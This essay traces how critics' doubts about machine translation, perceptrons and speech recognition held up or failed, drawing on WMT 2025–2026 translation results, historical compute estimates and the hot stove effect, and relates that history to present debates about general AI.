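The human translations ranked in the top group, meaning that no system scored reliably higher, for only six of 15 language pairs, including English to Estonian, Japanese and Korean. They ranked in the third group for English to Czech and English to Russian, and in the fourth for English to Serbian. The Serbian result does not prove that machines now translate into Serbian better than good translators do, because the quality of the human translations probably varied. A different sponsor paid for each language pair, so several agencies supplied them. In English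 to Icelandic, the human version beat Gemini by 20 points on a 100-point scale.

The contest also showed that automatic scores can be misleading. In the preliminary automatic ranking, Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system built on a model from the Chinese company Tencent, came first in every language pair but one. Human annotators placed it considerably lower. One of the language models the organisers used as judges also gave the Icelandic human translation a poor score, although the annotators thought it the best by far.

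In response, the organisers of the 2026 contest had people rate all the entries except obviously broken ones. WMT (2026) planned for 23 translation directions, including English into Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sámi, and counted failures to follow instructions about tone, terms or file format as translation errors. The organisers also encouraged the translators who wrote the human references to start from machine output, and provided no references for many language pairs, so it is getting harder to compare machine translations with purely human ones.

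By 2026, a typical shared-task entry translated the same text more than once. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft a translation of a passage and refine it repeatedly to produce a pool of candidates. A language model then compared every pair of candidates, and the one with the most wins became the final translation.

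*Hy-MT3* (2026), from Tencent, broadly compares translation systems on the 2026 test set, with and without "thinking", or writing out intermediate reasoning before answering. It also covers FLORES, an older and easier collection of sentences from Wikimedia sites. The main measure averages scores given by two language models, with a third as a check.

| System | FLORES, English pairs | WMT26, main measure | WMT26, check |
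|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, thinking (general) | 96.8 | 92.6 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, thinking (general) | 95.2 | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, thinking (general) | 95.1 | 89.2 | 81.3 |
| Hy-MT3, largest version (dedicated) | 94.8 | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| Index-Translate-35B (dedicated) | 93.0 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, not thinking (general) | 85.4 | 72.7 | 72.6 |
| Microsoft Translator (commercial service) | 89.1 | 66.5 | 67.0 |

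Microsoft's service beats the small Qwen model on FLORES but loses to it on WMT26, the harder test, by both measures. The order of the leaders is much less certain. DeepSeek's model ranks first on the main measure, but it is also one of the two judges. On the second measure, used as a check, two dedicated translation systems are level with GPT and Claude. Tencent has an obvious interest in the result, and the year before, automatic scoring had overrated a system built on its technology.

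Human raters also have trouble judging such small differences. Tencent asked ten professional annotators to score 651 translations between English and Chinese. When comparing two translations of the same text, an annotator agreed with the experts' final preference only 55 per cent of the time on average, and the language model judges agreed 60 per cent of the time.

Errors in human references can also distort rankings. In *REBEAL* (2026), whose title includes the claim that human references "are no longer the best translation", researchers planted errors in references and ranked nine systems against them. Most kinds of error hardly affected the rankings, but when the researchers swapped names and other entities, two of the automatic measures reversed the order of 8 of the 36 pairs of systems.

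### What still fails

Kocmi and colleagues reported that literary texts were the easiest category for the 2025 systems, but the English sample was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan fiction site. Ran Zhang, Wei Zhao and Steffen Eger studied published literature in 2024 and found that professional translations were consistently better than those by language models, which translated more literally and varied their wording less. Readers notice these faults of style over a whole book, but a count of errors can miss them.

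Many models still have trouble with long documents. The 2025 organisers asked each model to translate whole documents and keep the paragraph breaks, and they split up any document that a model failed to translate this way. GPT-4.1 translated 97 per cent of the documents whole, Gemini translated 95 per cent, Claude 4 managed 68 per cent, and the small Llama 3.1 model 27 per cent. A model that gets one paragraph at a time cannot keep names and pronouns consistent between paragraphs, the fault that Läubli and his colleagues found in 2018.

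Errors in the input caused even more trouble. Speech was the hardest category in 2025, probably because the systems translated automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. In Tencent's test on text that a program had extracted from photographs, GPT-6.1-Sol scored 52 out of 100 and Hy-MT3 scored 46.

Specialised vocabulary also causes errors. The organisers of WMT's terminology task say that general translation is nearly human "at least for high-resourced languages", but that translation of scientific, technical and legal texts is far from that level. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) describes a contest on scientific texts in English and Turkish. A small model tuned for the task corrected translations better than GPT-5.2, but all the models were well behind human experts at using the terms specialists had prescribed.

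Coverage of less common languages has improved quickly. On 64 such languages paired with Chinese, Tencent's previous model scored 64 out of 100, and its new model, which was trained on them, scored 92. These scores should be treated with caution because nobody knows how well the judges understand the languages. For Mandarin paired with Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh and Cantonese, GPT-6.1-Sol scored 92 on the main measure, but the same translations scored 72 on the check. Tencent left Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sámi out of its WMT26 figures. One team at the 2026 conference still used dictionaries and hand-written rules for Northern Sámi, according to the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*.

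### Use, and translators' work

By 2016 more than 500 million people were using Google Translate. Some evidence shows that unedited machine translation changes what people do. In 2014 eBay began translating listings automatically for Spanish-speaking buyers in Latin America, using a statistical system whose output nobody edited. Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu found that American exports to those buyers through the site then rose by about 11 per cent.

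Translation mistakes are more serious in a hospital. In 2021 Breena Taira and others had native speakers check Google's translations of common instructions for patients leaving an emergency department. The Spanish translations kept the meaning 94 per cent of the time, and the Armenian translations 55 per cent.

Machine translation also appears to have reduced the demand for translators. In 2025, Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes at Oxford compared American labour markets and found that translator employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimated that employers created about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than they otherwise would have. The Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members in January 2024. Of the translators who replied, 36 per cent said they had lost work to generative AI and 43 per cent said it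 had reduced their income. People who had lost work may have been more likely to answer.

### ALPAC's standard

The committee asked for useful text from a machine without human translation or editing, so the right test is whether the output is useful, not whether it is as good as a translator's.

Google's 2016 ratings help to date when machine translation became useful to general readers. Between English and French or Spanish, the old phrase-based system already scored about 5 out of 6, a level at which most of the meaning survives. Useful unedited translation of simple text between these languages therefore arrived before neural translation, probably in the late 2000s or early 2010s. The Chinese-to-English score rose from 3.7 to 4.3 in 2016, so that year is a reasonable date for more distant languages with plenty of training text. Whole articles took longer, and by 2024 or 2025 the best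 models translated them well in most of the languages WMT tested. For many smaller languages, useful translation arrived in the last year or two, if at all.

The cost of machine translation, ALPAC's other concern, has fallen to almost nothing. The organisers paid $250.80 for Gemini's translations of the entire 2025 test set, in about 30 language pairs, and $31.70 for GPT-4.1's.

Tencent's judges examined Hy-MT3's translations of 5,000 samples from real use. They rated only 2 per cent as poor, but marked at least one mistranslation in 32 per cent. That error rate is acceptable to a reader who wants to know what a news article or a product description says. Someone still has to check the whole translation of a contract or a dosage, because sentences with mistakes read as smoothly as the rest.

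## Which of the sceptics' statements were wrong, and when

Machine translation became useful to general readers a little over 40 years after ALPAC found no prospect of it in 1966. That alone doesn't make the committee wrong at the time, because a statement about prospects can be true for decades before it becomes false. The table lists the main claims of ALPAC, Minsky and Papert, and Pierce.

| Claim | Kind | When made | Later |
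|---|---|---|---|
| ALPAC, 1966: "there has been no machine translation of general scientific text" | Measurement | True, since every usable translation needed an editor | Untrue from the mid-1970s for specialists, and from about 2010 for general readers of simple text |
| ALPAC: "The supply of translators greatly exceeds the demand" | Measurement | True in the United States, for translation into English at 1960s prices | Did not apply to the European Commission in 1976 or to the web in the late 1990s |
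| ALPAC: "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" | Forecast | Reasonable | Wrong within ten years for rough reading, right for about 40 for general readers |
| ALPAC: people might do "cheap, hasty, and truncated jobs" better than machines | Forecast | Plausible | Wrong by the 1980s |
| ALPAC: fund computational linguistics as a science, including experiments in translation | Advice | Sound | Still sound, but few readers remembered it |
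| Minsky and Papert, 1969: perceptrons with tests of limited size cannot compute parity or connectedness for pictures of every size | Theorem | True | Still true |
| Minsky and Papert: extending perceptrons to many layers is "sterile" | Conjecture | Unsupported | False by 1986 on small problems and by 1989 on real postcodes |
| Pierce, 1969: typical speech research is "an experience, not an experiment" | Description, without a survey | Largely fair | Unfair to most funded work by the late 1980s |
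| Pierce: no sound economic use for 95 per cent accuracy on small vocabularies | Forecast | Doubtful | Wrong by 1977, when companies were selling recognisers |
| Pierce: a "general phonetic typewriter" needs a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English | Theoretical claim | Unproved | Did not hold for dictation by the mid-1990s, or for calls between strangers by 2017; open for speech of every kind |

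Several of these dates depend on what counts as useful. The National Academy of Sciences report described the goal as English "ultimately indistinguishable from text written by an American scientist". Machines still fell short of that standard on whole news articles in 2018. The Air Force's engineers had a lower standard and were reading unedited machine translations less than ten years after the report.

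ALPAC's forecast that machines would be least suited to quick, rough translation comes from a little-discussed appendix. In a 1963 experiment, conference interpreters read the minutes of a United Nations meeting and dictated a translation as they went. They produced 21 words a minute, four times as many as a team writing a full translation, and the quality was nearly as high. The committee reasoned that a person who has grasped the meaning goes straight to a grammatical sentence, whereas a machine works through a series of ungrammatical ones. The forecast proved wrong when quick, rough translation became Systran's main use at the European Commission.

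### The optimists' forecasts

Optimists made forecasts in the same years, and their record was mixed too.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Simon, 1960: machines able to take over any human function in an organisation in "much less than 25 years" | Wrong |
| Yngve, 1966: fully automatic translation will one day be feasible and economical | Right, but he gave no date |
| Unfinished Stanford reply to Pierce, 1969: useful voice control in limited settings, given machines ten times as powerful and a few years' work | Roughly right by 1977 |
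| ARPA's study group, 1971: a good chance of understanding connected speech with 1,000 words in five years | Right, in 1976 |
| Turn, 1974: speech a feasible and economical way to communicate with computers "in a few years" | Wrong, except for small vocabularies |

The Stanford writers and ARPA's group did well because they described a restricted task and what it would require. The Stanford writers also did better than Pierce on commercial use. Simon and Turn made claims about nearly everything based on programs that worked on narrow problems.

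### From one method to a whole field

The critics' measurements and theorems have held up well. Liu, in *reading perceptron book*, a commentary on Minsky and Papert's proofs, found one exception, in their attempt to extend the symmetry argument behind their parity theorem to infinitely large pictures. Liu gives a counterexample to that proof and could not find another proof, but nothing else in Minsky and Papert's book uses the result. Minsky and Papert also conjectured that a robot wandering over a picture, with fixed memory and no way to mark its place, could not tell whether a figure is connected. Liu found no sign that anyone has settled this.

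People went wrong when they applied correct results to machines that the results did not cover. Suppose a picture has three regions of equal size, A, B and C. A single threshold unit can tell whether A contains more lit points than C, by giving each point in A a weight of 1 and each point in C a weight of −1. A second unit can do the same for B and C. Minsky and Papert proved that if there is a fixed limit on how many points each of a perceptron's tests can examine, the perceptron cannot tell, for pictures of every size, whether A and B each contain more lit points than C. A network with one more layer can do this with three units, because the third answers "yes" only when both of the others do. The theorem is therefore not a limit on neural networks in general.

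According to Papert, connectionists in the 1980s accepted that *Perceptrons* had identified serious limits on single-layer networks, but objected that it had presented such networks as the heart of connectionism. Minsky and Papert did encourage this mistake. Liu points out that the book contains no experiments and studies learning only where a single output unit adjusts its weights.

ALPAC reasoned similarly. Its four samples came from systems built on dictionaries and hand-written rules, the only kind available, so they were poor evidence about untried methods. The committee thought a breakthrough very unlikely, but its only reasons were the failure of existing systems and the lack of basic knowledge that Yngve had described.

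The critics also tended to treat "not soon" as if it meant "not worth funding". ALPAC's argument for this rested on need, and it wrote that its attitude might have been different if the need for machine translation had been pressing. It regarded as "decisive" the fact that no intelligence organisation had asked for more money for human translators, and it had heard that the agencies had too few analysts to read more translations. This was good evidence of what officials wanted in 1965, but the value of long-term research depended much more on how much translation people would want if it cost almost nothing.

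Pierce thought engineers should wait for science. Liberman writes that this view was typical of the men who led American engineering research during and after the Second World War. Pierce's own career supported it, because he had supervised the team that developed the transistor, which grew out of physics. Speech recognition became an exception because engineers could measure whether a change helped without knowing why it did.

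### When the critic asked for more research

ALPAC is a hard case for this explanation, because the committee wanted research to continue as science and even listed statistics among the subjects to support. In the statement that accompanied the report, Pierce added that researchers could deal with real problems only when their grammar, dictionary and "available corpus" (the text they had to work on) were above a certain size. This was a good description of what IBM's group would need twenty years later.

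American research on machine translation shrank anyway, and the committee's recommendations help to explain why. The committee rejected the practical justification for the work, which had been the sponsoring agencies' main reason to pay for it. Pierce named the National Science Foundation as the most reasonable source of money for the scientific work, which left the field with one main funder that would have to weigh it against all the other sciences.

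The committee also wanted "people who are competent to judge modern linguistic work" to review proposals. In the late 1960s this would have meant linguists whom Chomsky had turned against statistical models. Nobody seems to have sent them a proposal for statistical translation, but they might have reacted much like the referee who dismissed IBM's work in 1988. The advice was sound in principle, but following it exactly might still not have produced the method that worked.

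### What a 1970 computer could have trained

Whether steady funding would have brought success sooner depends partly on how fast the computers were. For each training example, back-propagation takes about six arithmetic operations per connection, with one multiplication and one addition each for the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight change. The 1987 VAX that could train 10,000 weights on two letters a second was therefore doing about 120,000 operations a second.

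A good laboratory computer of 1970, such as the PDP-10, did perhaps 100,000 arithmetic operations per second. The fastest computer, the CDC 7600, did about ten million in ordinary use and cost about $5 million. The table shows roughly how long one training run of some later systems would have taken at those speeds.

| System | Operations | Laboratory computer, 1970 | Fastest computer, 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
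| Exclusive-or network, 1986 | 10⁵ | 1 second | Instant |
| NETtalk, 1987 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 3 days | 50 minutes |
| LeCun's digit reader, 1989 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 3 weeks | 5 hours |
| IBM's first translation test, 1990 | 10¹¹ | 2 weeks | 3 hours |
| Candide, 1993 | 10¹⁴ | 40 years | 5 months |
| Toronto's ImageNet network, 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 140,000 years | 1,400 years |

The Toronto figure is so large because the network used its weights about 700 million times for each picture. The translation figures are cruder than the others. IBM's first test had 117,000 sentence pairs with about ten words on each side, which makes about 12 million possible word pairings. Ten operations for each pairing and ten rounds of training come to about a billion operations. The table's figure is a hundred times that because IBM's model did more than pair words. The Candide figure is based on each of the 1993 workstations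 being about as fast as the CDC 7600. They were probably faster, so five months is more likely to be too short than too long.

The 17 million parameters of the first test would have filled most of a large disk in 1970. Fetching them from the disk would have made translation much slower than the table suggests.

Papert was therefore right about the demonstrations of 1986. A student with a PDP-10 could have trained an exclusive-or network in minutes and NETtalk in a few days. The digit reader would have been slow to develop without a faster machine, because research takes many training runs. Candide would have needed the kind of machine that governments bought to design weapons, and in 1993 it was still no better than Systran. The Toronto network could not have been trained on any computer of the time.

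A lack of data was less of an obstacle to machine translation than it seems. ALPAC found that typing accounted for about $1.50 of the $16 that the Joint Publications Research Service charged per 1,000 words. At that rate, typing the text of IBM's first test, a little over two million words, would have cost about $3,500. IBM had picked those sentences from a much larger collection of parliamentary debates, roughly 200 million words in the two languages, which would have cost about $300,000 to type. Punching the text onto cards and checking it might have cost several times more. Pierce wanted at least $600,000 a year for each research centre, so one or two years of one centre's money would probably have paid for all this, but nobody asked because nobody had a use for the text.

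The 1.2 million colour photographs, however, take up about 240 billion characters at the size Toronto used, or some 2,400 of the largest disk packs of 1970. They came from the internet, which did not exist then.

### The argument over hardware

Liu has argued that computing power did not hold neural networks back. The successes around 1990 needed only about 20,000 weights, and one of them, the backgammon program TD-Gammon, took about 2 × 10¹³ operations to train. Liu assumed that a dollar bought a million operations per second in 1970 and concluded that $10,000 of equipment could have trained TD-Gammon in about a day. That price is far too low. The CDC 7600 cost about 50 cents for each operation per second, so $10,000 of equipment at that price would have needed about thirty years.

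Liu's other suggestion is better. The Stanford Research Institute's Minos II machine, built in 1962, stored its weights in a grid of magnetic cores. Circuits of that kind could switch about 10,000 times a second. A machine that updated 10,000 weights at once at that speed would do 100 million operations a second, ten times as many as the CDC 7600, and could train TD-Gammon in two or three days.

A computer engineer who discussed the idea with Liu thought that such a machine would inevitably have been expensive. An ordinary computer reuses a small amount of circuitry and keeps most of its data on cheap disks or tapes until it needs them. A neural network uses every weight for every answer, so it must be able to access all of them quickly. The engineer added that the early successes were hardly useful. Programs with hand-designed features could read printed letters with much less computing,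 and even a digit reader would have saved the post office only a little money.

The objection about cost is fair, although nobody built the machine, so its cost is unknown. The objection about usefulness is irrelevant. Learning exclusive-or and the two family trees had no practical use in 1986, but it showed that hidden units could learn, and that was enough to bring researchers and money back. A similar demonstration in 1971 would have disproved Minsky and Papert's "sterile" conjecture while their book was still new.

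### Ideas that were available and unused

Liu's *backstory of backpropagation* traces the calculation behind back-propagation to control engineers of the 1950s. To steer a vehicle efficiently, they worked backwards from the end of its journey to find how a small change at each moment would affect the final result. Back-propagation works backwards in the same way through the layers of a network instead of moments in time.

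Rosenblatt came close to a reliable way of training networks with a hidden layer. His 1962 book describes a "back-propagating error-correction procedure", which used improvised rules to guess the errors of the hidden units from the errors at the output. The procedure became unstable unless the first layer changed much more slowly than the second. The same book discusses units with smooth outputs, which would have given him a slope to follow. At Stanford, Widrow and his student Ted Hoff were already following the slope of the error to train a single layer, but nobody combined their method with Rosenblatt's two ideas.

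Liu's first guess is bad luck. Other guesses are that researchers copied real nerve cells, which they believed either fire or don't, and that they expected a method that follows the slope to get stuck in poor solutions. With cheap computing, they would have found that it rarely does. None of these reasons has much to do with funding. Rosenblatt missed the answer even though he worked on the problem while the Navy was paying him generously.

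Funding might have helped later. Werbos had the method by 1971, according to Liu, but his attempts to publish it failed until about 1982. Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis was in Finnish. A larger field, with more conferences and more students looking for topics, would have been more likely to notice either of them.

Statistical methods for language had been neglected well before ALPAC reported. Liberman retells Jelinek's story about taking a job at Cornell in 1962. The linguist Charles Hockett, later one of ALPAC's original members, had said he hoped Jelinek would help him apply information theory to linguistics. When Jelinek asked about starting, Hockett said he had lost interest and was now composing operas. Jelinek spent the next ten years working on information theory without applying it to language.

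### How much time the fields lost

Speech recognition offers something close to a controlled trial, because IBM's group worked steadily from 1972 while most American laboratories stayed away. The group had the right method from early on and a rich employer, yet it needed twelve years to get Tangora to keep up with a speaker. By the 1989 estimate, keeping up with continuous speech took a hundred times the speed of the fastest computer of 1970. More groups would have found improvements sooner and might have started sharing tests before the mid-1980s, so their absence probably delayed the field by a few years.

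It is more doubtful that steady funding would have brought success sooner in translation. European and Japanese governments kept paying for research through the 1970s and 1980s, and this produced larger rule-based systems. American agencies would probably have funded the same, since nearly everyone in the field believed in rules. Only a group that already believed in statistical methods would have typed out 200 million words, and such groups were rare even in well-funded years. Steady funding might have produced a Systran for more languages by 1980, but it probably would not have produced a statistical system like IBM's Candide much earlier.

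For neural networks, *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the common estimate that misreading the theorems led people to abandon the research for more than a decade. That fits the 15 years between Werbos's discovery and the papers of 1986, whose demonstrations would have run on the machines of 1970. But the estimate holds only if researchers would have found or noticed the method had they not been discouraged, and Rosenblatt's own failure counts against that.

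The loss was smaller for the results that finally convinced everyone. In 1997 the fastest computer in the world, which the US government used to simulate nuclear weapons, could in principle have done the arithmetic for the Toronto network in about five days. Researchers could therefore have matched the 2012 result at most 15 years earlier, and only with that computer and a collection of labelled photographs that nobody had. They had known how to train hidden units since 1986, but for most of the 26 years to 2012 they were waiting for faster chips and more pictures.

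## How the reaction outran the evidence, and what that shows about doubts today

### How much support the fields lost

Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, argues in his column for Communications of the ACM that AI research did not suffer a general collapse in the 1970s, although many histories place the troubles of these three fields within one. His best evidence is the membership of the special interest group for artificial intelligence at the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. The group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. By then one ACM member in eleven belonged to it, although the ACM as a whole had grown by less than half since 1969. The international AI conference of 1977 drew nearly 1,000 people.

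The start of the collapse is usually dated to 1973, when the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report on AI for the British research council. Haigh doubts that the report, which mainly attacked one Edinburgh laboratory, stopped funding in other countries. He points out that in the same year Congress barred ARPA from paying for research with no direct military use, a decision unrelated to whether AI was working.

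Membership of a society measures interest, not research money, and Haigh accepts that the few laboratories that depended on large ARPA contracts may have suffered. His figures also count people who thought of themselves as working in AI. By then, most neural network researchers had left or been left out, and translation and speech had their own communities, so the group could triple in size while all three fields shrank.

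| Field | American government support before | What remained | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | About $2 million a year to 1965, including related subjects | A few projects, and the Air Force's use of Systran | About 1990 |
| Neural networks | Navy grants and many small projects | Scattered theorists, mostly in university posts | Mid-1980s |
| Speech recognition | $3 million a year, 1971–1976 | Engineering for small vocabularies | Mid-1980s |

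In each field, funders cut more than the critics' findings justified. ALPAC and Minsky and Papert had both left room for more research, and ARPA let its speech programme lapse just after Harpy met the targets, so disappointment with the results can't fully explain the cuts.

Some projects in translation and neural networks had closed before the critics published, so the critics did not cause all of the decline. A well-known case from medicine shows the risk of blaming one publication. Doctors long thought that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, until researchers in the 1980s found that a bacterium caused most of them. According to the usual account, doctors abandoned an earlier version of the bacterial theory in 1954, when the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer, whose method could not detect the right kind of bacteria, reported finding none in the stomachs of 1,180 people.

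Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the medical literature from the ten years before Palmer's paper and found that researchers had already given up the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. Attempts to repeat earlier findings about particular bacteria had failed, and an operation that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. Radomski and colleagues conclude that Palmer's paper did not play the crucial role people give it. The ALPAC report and *Perceptrons* mattered more than Palmer's paper did, but they too gave reasons for a retreat that had already begun.

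### From methods to people

The doubts of 1966 concerned a few programs that translated Russian with dictionaries and rules. They soon spread to the whole subject, and then to anyone interested in it. Hutchins remembers people hiding their interest. In 1989 the Japanese, who had a large translation programme of their own, still framed a national survey of machine translation as an answer to ALPAC's recommendations. In 1996 Hutchins complained that many people still repeated as "indisputable fact" that machine translation had failed. By then the European Commission was using it for well over a thousand documents a month.

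Pierce accused speech researchers of deceiving themselves as well as their funders, then wrote that "we may pity workers whom we cannot respect", a line that Liberman quotes. Researchers could not answer such personal criticism by improving a recogniser.

Neural networks nearly disappeared from the textbooks. In another column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, Haigh looks at what students learned. The most widely used early textbook, published in 1977 by Patrick Winston of MIT, never mentioned neural networks, although Winston specialised in machine learning and computer vision, two subjects they now dominate. Elaine Rich's rival book of 1983 gave two sentences to learning programs that start from a random network, and said that "none of them have met with any degree of success". Hopfield had published his network the year before, and Fukushima's was three years old.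 Students who relied on either book could not judge whether the dismissal was fair. People who kept working on networks often called their work pattern recognition or machine learning, because "artificial intelligence" had come to mean the symbolic kind.

Statistical methods for language had also gone from enthusiasm to contempt. In 1956 Claude Shannon warned that his information theory had become a bandwagon and that its "somewhat artificial prosperity" could collapse overnight. Within a year Chomsky published his objection to statistical models of grammar. Liberman illustrates the result with a story about Ken Church, who was writing a thesis on speech recognition at MIT in the late 1970s. Liberman suggested that he attach probabilities to his grammar rules. Church turned this down with a joke and quoted a professor who thought that counting higher than one was a mistake. In the 1980s Church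 became one of the leading advocates of statistical methods.

Robert Moore, later a researcher at Google, first heard Jelinek speak in 1984, the year IBM's dictation system began to keep up with a person dictating. Moore recalls in *Remembering Fred Jelinek* (Chelba, 2010), a collection of memories, that he was so steeped in formal grammars that he was sure Jelinek's approach "could not possibly be useful". He changed his mind gradually from about 1989, when he started meeting Jelinek at DARPA's workshops, where groups reported their results on shared tests.

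Another contributor, Fernando Pereira, remembers a doubt that ended sooner, when he presented a new way of representing speech recognition models and Jelinek was sceptical. Researchers later used Pereira's software in successful experiments at a summer workshop, and Jelinek became a strong supporter. Pereira thinks in hindsight that Jelinek was right to wait for the experiments. Jelinek's scepticism did little harm because he kept going to places where somebody might prove him wrong.

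### The hot stove effect

Few of the people who gave up on these fields did that. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), Jerker Denrell and James March, who studied how organisations learn, gave a general reason why mistaken doubts last longer than mistaken hopes. They called it the hot stove effect, after the idea that a cat burned by a hot stove will never sit on a stove again, even a cold one. People who overrate an option keep trying it and discover their mistake, but people who underrate it stop trying it and never collect the evidence that would correct them.

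Suppose an option yields either +10 or −8 with equal chances, for an average of +1, while doing nothing yields 0. A thousand laboratories each try the option once, estimate its value as the average of their own results, and try again only if that estimate is above 0. Half of them get −8 and stop. The other half get +10 and try again. Of these, 250 get another +10 and 250 get −8, which lowers their average to +1.

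| | Average belief after one try | After two tries |
|---|---|---|
| 500 laboratories whose first result was −8 | −8 | −8, because they stopped |
| 500 laboratories whose first result was +10 | +10 | +5.5 |
| All 1,000 | +1 | −1.25 |

After the first round, each laboratory's belief is wrong, but the average is right. After the second, the optimists have moved towards the truth, while the pessimists have quit and kept their old beliefs. The average is therefore too low, and it keeps falling even though no laboratory has reasoned badly about its own results. If every remaining laboratory eventually learned the true value of +1, the average belief would be −3.5. It ends up lower still because some of the initially lucky laboratories also have a bad run and quit.

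The bias can appear even when people only cut back on sampling after bad results, without stopping completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024), a learner samples an option worth 0 on average twice, then takes ten more samples if the first results were good and only one more if they were bad. An initial average of +1 shrinks to about +0.17, because the ten new results outweigh the first two, while an initial average of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67. Across many learners, the average final estimate is too low, and about 59 per cent of learners end up with an estimate below 0. Speech recognition after Pierce's letter resembles this case more than one in which sampling stops completely. Most groups that stayed in the field switched to small vocabularies of separate words, and so gathered little evidence about continuous speech.

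Denrell also considers learners who follow the rules of probability exactly and allow for the size of each sample. Their estimates are correct on average, but if good early results lead to more sampling, most of these learners still end up with an estimate below the average, while a minority end up with high ones. So most well-informed people can underrate a method without any of them having been careless, and committees usually reflect the majority view.

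Researchers have tested the effect in experiments and in data from real organisations. *Hot Stove Effect*, a web page on this research, lists work showing that executives who had been through a bankruptcy later took fewer risks, and that people underestimate strangers' honesty because they avoid the dealings that would show it. It lists no work on research funding, so applying the model to the three fields is an analogy that no study supports.

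The analogy fits some parts of the history better than others. The −8 in the example is bad luck, whereas the translations that ALPAC examined were poor because the systems were poor. Machine translation later became more promising as computers became faster and text became available in machine-readable form. A funder that has stopped looking will miss such an improvement, just as it would fail to discover that an earlier bad result was bad luck. There was also little chance of thousands of laboratories getting different results, because a handful of agencies paid for almost everything. One bad experience could therefore end most of the research at once.

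The effect weakens when something makes people try what they would have avoided, such as a friend's habits or a manager's orders. In these fields, the exceptions were organisations that had their own reasons to try the technology and didn't need to believe that the American critics were wrong. IBM wanted uses for its computers, the European Commission had too many documents to translate, and NHK wanted to understand vision.

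Protection of this kind can also keep bad projects going. Denrell and March note that slower or less precise learning makes people more willing to try risky and new things, but also more likely to persist with options that are bad in the long run. Eurotra, the European project that never produced a large working translation system, is one example. Cyc is a bigger one. Doug Lenat began it in 1983 to give a computer an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge, written out by hand. This goal was close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had called "chimerical" in 1960. Lenat estimated the work at 2,000 person-years and, according to Communications of the ACM, got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from an industrial consortium. Cyc now has 30 million rules, but Lenat's larger hopes for it have not come true.

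### The fields that did not come back

Machine translation, neural networks and speech recognition are famous as victims of overcorrection because they eventually succeeded. Any general lesson drawn from them therefore rests on cases chosen for their success. Measuring how often dismissed ideas recover would require a list of all the ideas that researchers have dismissed, and nobody has compiled one. Such a list would be long. When the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge told a colleague that he planned to write the story of AI through its failed ideas, she warned him that the book would be very long.

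Expert systems would be on the list. These programs applied hundreds of rules that "knowledge engineers" had drawn from interviews with specialists, and companies and governments invested heavily in them in the early 1980s. The best-known, XCON, started with 480 rules and configured computers for the manufacturer DEC, which claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that.

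In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale warned a conference that expectations were too high, and described a worst case in which start-ups failed, large firms lost interest, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. Most of this happened within about five years. AI recovered in the 2010s through neural networks, so the people who doubted expert systems in 1984 were soon proved right about the market, and their doubts about the method have held up for four decades.

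Even within the three fields, the doubts about hand-written rules and single-layer perceptrons were largely sound. Researchers later returned to the same goals with different methods. Dostert promoted the wrong method, so the success of machine translation since 2016 does little for his reputation as a forecaster.

Whether leaving a field was a mistake also depends on how long the field took to succeed. A 35-year-old linguist who left machine translation in 1966, because she thought it would not work well during her career, would have retired in the 1990s and been right about general text. The decision was a mistake only for a funder with a longer horizon or for the field as a whole.

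### Two uses of the same history

People who argue about general AI, meaning systems that could do most of the intellectual work people do, draw on this history in opposite ways. Some use the broken promises to discount present claims. In a 2021 essay on why AI is harder than researchers think, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recalled the 1958 promises about the perceptron. She argued that researchers repeatedly make the same few mistakes, including treating success on a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence.

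Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton made a related argument in "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. They picture progress as a ladder of generality, where people on each rung tend to think the next step will take them to the top. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop thought this when they proposed a two-month study by ten men. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have climbed many rungs since then, but doubt that anyone can tell from the present rung how many are left. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, at the pace organisations adopt new tools.

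Others cite the mistaken dismissals as a reason to give today's doubts less weight. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), wrote in 2019 that the "bitter lesson" of 70 years of AI is that general methods which exploit more computing power beat methods built on human knowledge. Speech recognition is one of his main examples. He describes the ARPA programme of the 1970s as a contest that the statistical methods won. This is an oversimplification, because Harpy won without Dragon's full statistical method, which took over only in the 1980s. The example still supports his argument once the date is corrected.

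Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put the point more strongly in June 2024. He wrote that sceptics had kept naming things deep learning would never do, and that the lesson was never to bet against it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that public opinion swings every few months between believing that AI has hit a wall and getting excited about a breakthrough, while the systems improve steadily. Amodei sells such systems, and Dostert and Rosenblatt also had work to promote, but he could cite several years of measurements and they could not.

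The experience of the 1950s gives more reason to discount predicted dates than the goals themselves. Dostert expected useful translation in three to five years, but general readers waited more than fifty. An official who ignored his date but kept an open mind about his goal would have done well. The mistaken dismissals are evidence against concluding that a goal is out of reach because one method has failed. They are not evidence that the present method will work, or of when the goal will be reached.

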